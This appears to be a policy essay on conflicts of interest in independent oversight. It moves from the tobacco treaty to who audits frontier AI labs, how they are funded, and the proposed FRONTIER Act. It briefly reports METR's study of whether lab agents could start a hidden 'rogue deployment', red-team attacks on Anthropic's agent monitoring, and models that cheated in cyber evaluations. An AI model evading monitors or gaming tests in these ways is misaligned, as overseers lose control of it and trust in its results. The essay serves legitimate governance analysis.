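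The treaty is this strict because of the companies' record. In 2006 an American judge ruled that the leading cigarette makers had for decades deceived the public about smoking, partly through research bodies they presented as independent. The treaty's supporters also argue that a company whose profits depend on smoking cannot share the aim of ending it.

It is hard to tell how well Article 5.3 works, because countries that apply it strictly tend to have strong tobacco policies anyway. Many governments ignore it. The Philippines joined the treaty in 2005, but its main tobacco law gives the industry a seat on the committee that oversees the law. In a 2023 index of industry interference compiled by anti-tobacco campaigners, more countries had got worse than had improved. The campaigners have a cause to promote, and their scores rely on public reports of meetings and lobbying, so a secretive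 government may look better than an open one.

Excluding companies also deprives governments of information. This matters little for cigarettes, whose dangers independent scientists have understood for decades, but more when a company knows things about its product that nobody else does. Governments can reduce the loss by requiring companies to hand over their data without giving them a part in the decision, and the Article 5.3 guidelines recommend requiring information from tobacco companies.

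| Safeguard | Bias it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Interests that readers do not know about | Mixed, mostly from laboratory experiments | Readers correct too little, and advisers may exaggerate more |
| Registration in advance | Choosing the best result afterwards | Suggestive, from comparisons over time | The company still chooses the question and the comparator |
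| Auditors the company does not choose | Lenient reports that win repeat business | Strong, but from one two-year experiment | It needs re-checks and a regulator that acts |
| Pooled research funding | A sponsor's control over topics and publication | Limited to a few prominent cases | A single large funder can fix the purpose in advance |
| Approval by a public agency | A company's judgement of its own product | Strong on ineffective drugs, disputed on user fees | The agency may grow too close to the companies |
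| Exclusion from policy | Industry influence on the rules | Weak, because nobody has a good comparison | Governments ignore it, and may lose useful knowledge |

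## Who checks AI companies, and who pays the checkers

In late 2026, most outside assessment of frontier models happens because a lab agreed to it. No regulator assigns auditors to AI labs at random, as Gujarat's pollution regulator now does for polluting factories.

| Assessor | Who pays | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit | Donors, while labs supply free use of their models | Exercises lasting weeks, and open-ended access at Anthropic since October |
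| Commercial testers such as Apollo Research and Irregular | Usually the lab | Whatever the contract allows |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | Early access to models that labs choose to share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | American taxpayers | Up to 30 days with a model before release, if the lab agrees |

A lab can legally refuse any of these arrangements. It might hesitate to refuse CAISI, though, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

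### What a lab lets an assessor see and publish

The broadest of these exercises was a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down.

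METR had needed a lab's permission to publish in some earlier projects, but the companies in this pilot had no right to approve the public report. However, until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without explanation, and METR would not have told readers. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings. Drug companies created a similar gap in the evidence by leaving unfavourable trials unpublished.

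METR admitted that its need for good relations with the labs affected its decisions. It challenged few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question.

Even brief access can reveal faults. METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Another three-week exercise, at OpenAI, was similar. A METR employee carried it out with someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and METR published the results in October. Both exercises found weaknesses the companies had not known about.

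Some of the secrecy problems in outside testing have a technical solution. A lab does not want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and a tester does not want the lab to see the questions in advance and train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how a nonprofit called AVERI tested Google's Gemini without either side revealing these to the other. Both first approved the code that would run the test. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. The test showed that the method works, but the public learned little about Gemini because AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and published no safety score.

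### Four levels of audit

AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" indicating how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a single system. The paper calls this the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including AI that only its staff use. This is the near-term goal for the leading labs. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

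The scale is useful because "independently audited" could describe an audit at any level. A lab that passed a first-level audit might have shown the auditor only what it chose to.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a lab. They want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They say researchers should urgently explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not choose one in their main recommendations.

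In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) address the narrower question of whether a lab follows its own safety framework, which they distinguish from whether the framework is good enough. A lab with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year, and a lab about to fail could change its framework first.

Possible reviewers of AI companies include the four biggest accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors and testers such as METR. Most of these could have conflicts of interest. The accounting firms and consultancies sell other services to technology companies, and a law firm may want the AI company it reviews as a client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress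 barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit.

Reviews also carry risks for the lab. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Labs therefore have a sound reason to limit what reviewers see, but they can also use it as an excuse to limit access too much.

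The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues suggest would look only at documents such as organisation charts. The company would announce that a review had taken place but would not publish the result or have to delay anything. This might help the company's managers, but it would give outsiders almost no information.

### The dispute over METR

In the September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. He compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside large banks. David Sacks, one of the critics named in Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), said METR was entwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

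METR has personal ties to AI companies. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano and Amodei once shared a house, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article relaying New York Post reporting. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

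Former lab employees also know where to look for problems, and they do not always leave on good terms. Tom Cunningham, the economist who complained that OpenAI's research team was becoming its advocacy arm, now works at METR.

Kevin Bass, a blogger, claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares ultimately pay for METR. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund much of the research on AI risk through Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated Bass's claim without checking it. The article cites a Forbes estimate that the couple gave up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit vehicle, a stake worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit.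 Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR all along but acknowledges having no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is its chief executive.

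METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs or at their direction. It names many of its funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also discloses that labs give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models.

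This answers the accusation that Anthropic pays METR, but not the one about investors. The donation rule applies to lab employees, so a foundation that owns Anthropic shares could still give METR money directly or through another organisation. However, the $10 million is a small part of METR's funding, and nobody has shown that a donor influenced a finding.

Donors who fund research on AI risk might also prefer an assessor that finds a lot of it. That would push METR towards alarm, while its friendships and need for access push it towards leniency. But METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects the company. METR's own account of the pilot is better evidence of influence, since METR reports that it softened its approach to keep working with the labs.

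METR could reduce one conflict of interest by paying for the tokens, since $71 million would buy a lot of testing. But labs do not sell access to their unreleased models, so METR would still need their goodwill to test the models that matter most.

### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic carried out Amodei's promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. This improves on the pilot, but readers still cannot judge such a dispute for themselves.

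METR is the only assessor with this much access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator. Those at the middle level can publish freely, as METR can, but get less information. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to give outside evaluators similar access.

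Anthropic also set conditions for evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits the second condition poorly because it receives free tokens and relies on access. The six evaluators also work separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and those colleagues cannot see their work.

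Unlike METR's team, bank supervisors cannot be sent home by the company they examine, which is an important difference. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Government supervisors can also grow too close to a company. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its staff too deferential. One person told him that supervisors placed inside a bank began to take its side within weeks.

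Six people also cannot read everything a company of thousands produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called the arrangement a pilot and said the test was whether Anthropic would add more evaluators as its models improved. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed it as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

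### Assessors with something to sell

Unlike METR, Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay a market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a mature testing industry needs fair pay. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from those companies, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them. These rules remove the crudest incentives but not the hope of another contract, which was enough to corrupt many audits in Gujarat.

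The consultancy Accenture has a larger commercial tie to Anthropic. Clubic lists it among the partners in Anthropic's system of outside evaluators. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture may assess Anthropic's safety competently, but it also earns money by persuading its clients that Claude is safe to use.

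Assessors can also gain by making AI look dangerous. The start-up Gray Swan tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, publishes results, and sells protection against such behaviour. Companies that read about the dangers may well want to buy the protection.

Gray Swan also has a tie to one of the leading labs through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. This does not show that Gray Swan's results are wrong, but whoever designs a test can affect which models do well on it. The best check would be for an organisation with no product to sell to run its own tests.

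*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) shows how an assessor can properly disclose this kind of conflict. The research agenda combines the views of more than 20 experts on what would make AI more secure. Most of its authors work for RAND, a nonprofit, or for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to labs and governments. *AI Security Priorities* states plainly that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

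Five of the experts' top ten priorities closely match recommendations that the disclosure links to one of the two companies. These priorities include audit protocols for AI companies and permission systems for AI agents. The experts may simply have been right, since people often start companies to solve problems they consider important.

RAND gave the full disclosure to the paper's reviewers and asked them whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' companies. This is a better use of disclosure than printing it for readers, because reviewers can ask for changes before publication. In Cain's experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict could only guess how far to discount the advice. One author works at Palo Alto Networks, a large company that sells security products for AI, but the disclosure does not cover whether her employer would gain.

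*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments favour audited AI when they buy. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and a company that insures AI. The people who know enough to design an audit system would often earn money from one.

### Government testers

AISI and CAISI have no products to sell, and a lab cannot threaten their budgets. But each belongs to a government department with other goals.

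AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies. In 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their AI in public services, and the OpenAI agreement also covered possible investment in Britain. An embarrassing test result could complicate those relationships. AISI's findings so far don't suggest it holds back, since it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI also helps fund METR, so when the two agree about a model, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected testers.

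CAISI has a more obvious interest. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, the department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology as well as to test models. CAISI ran the test Anthropic cited, in which a DeepSeek model obeyed far more malicious requests than American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but the department that published them also promotes American exports. CAISI's tests of American models would be more convincing if it published them in as much detail as the DeepSeek results.

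### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest American labs to undergo outside assessment. It divides developers into three tiers and adds duties at each.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
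| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A lab that spent $10 billion on a dangerous model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no auditor. Anthropic's own proposal would cover such a lab, because either revenue or spending is enough.

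The annual auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must get access to everything it reasonably needs, although the company can limit it to reading documents on the premises and restrict its notes. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These rules resemble Apollo's and have the same weakness, which is that an auditor hoping to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

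The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would grant licences and write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, including what assessors must reveal about their funding. An applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The under secretary's rules would determine whether METR could qualify, given its free tokens and its staff's friendships.

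Very large developers would still choose and pay their assessors, but the bill limits what they gain from it. Each report goes to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot suppress an unwelcome one. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and can review redactions. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected. These provisions don't stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with another licensed one, although the government would already have the first assessor's report.

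Assessors apply a loose standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An assessor would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and a developer could defend a risky model by predicting enormous benefits.

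Assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over such disasters, unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct. Few organisations would accept the job without some protection, because one mistake could ruin them. But under this immunity, a careless assessor would risk little except losing its licence.

Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of system, wants a competitive market of assessors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill for drawing on the industry's specialists. The history of credit ratings is a reason to be wary of such competition. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and American courts often treated ratings as opinions that investors could not sue over. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments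 that later collapsed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that the two largest agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, won business from them.

The bill partly addresses this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. But companies would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the under secretary first licenses one able to take on a client. If the department were slow to license assessors, that duty would be delayed, and if no applicant qualified, it would never start.

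Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with support from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day and lists no later action as of September. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic has drafted its own version of the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were strong enough.

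### What California and the EU already require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to state in their reports on new models how much those assessors were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it used none. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

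Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The company still chooses the evaluators, and while qualified evaluators are scarce, the exception for failing to find one could become a loophole.

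The code also requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access to their models after release. METR's free tokens look like a favour that a lab could withdraw if it disliked the results. An evaluator owes a lab less for free access that a rule requires, but companies still write the criteria for who qualifies under the code.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a company that refuses access. The company doesn't choose or pay these experts and can't dismiss them. The Commission still has to find people with enough expertise, many of whom have worked with the labs. METR is one of the organisations already under paid contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.
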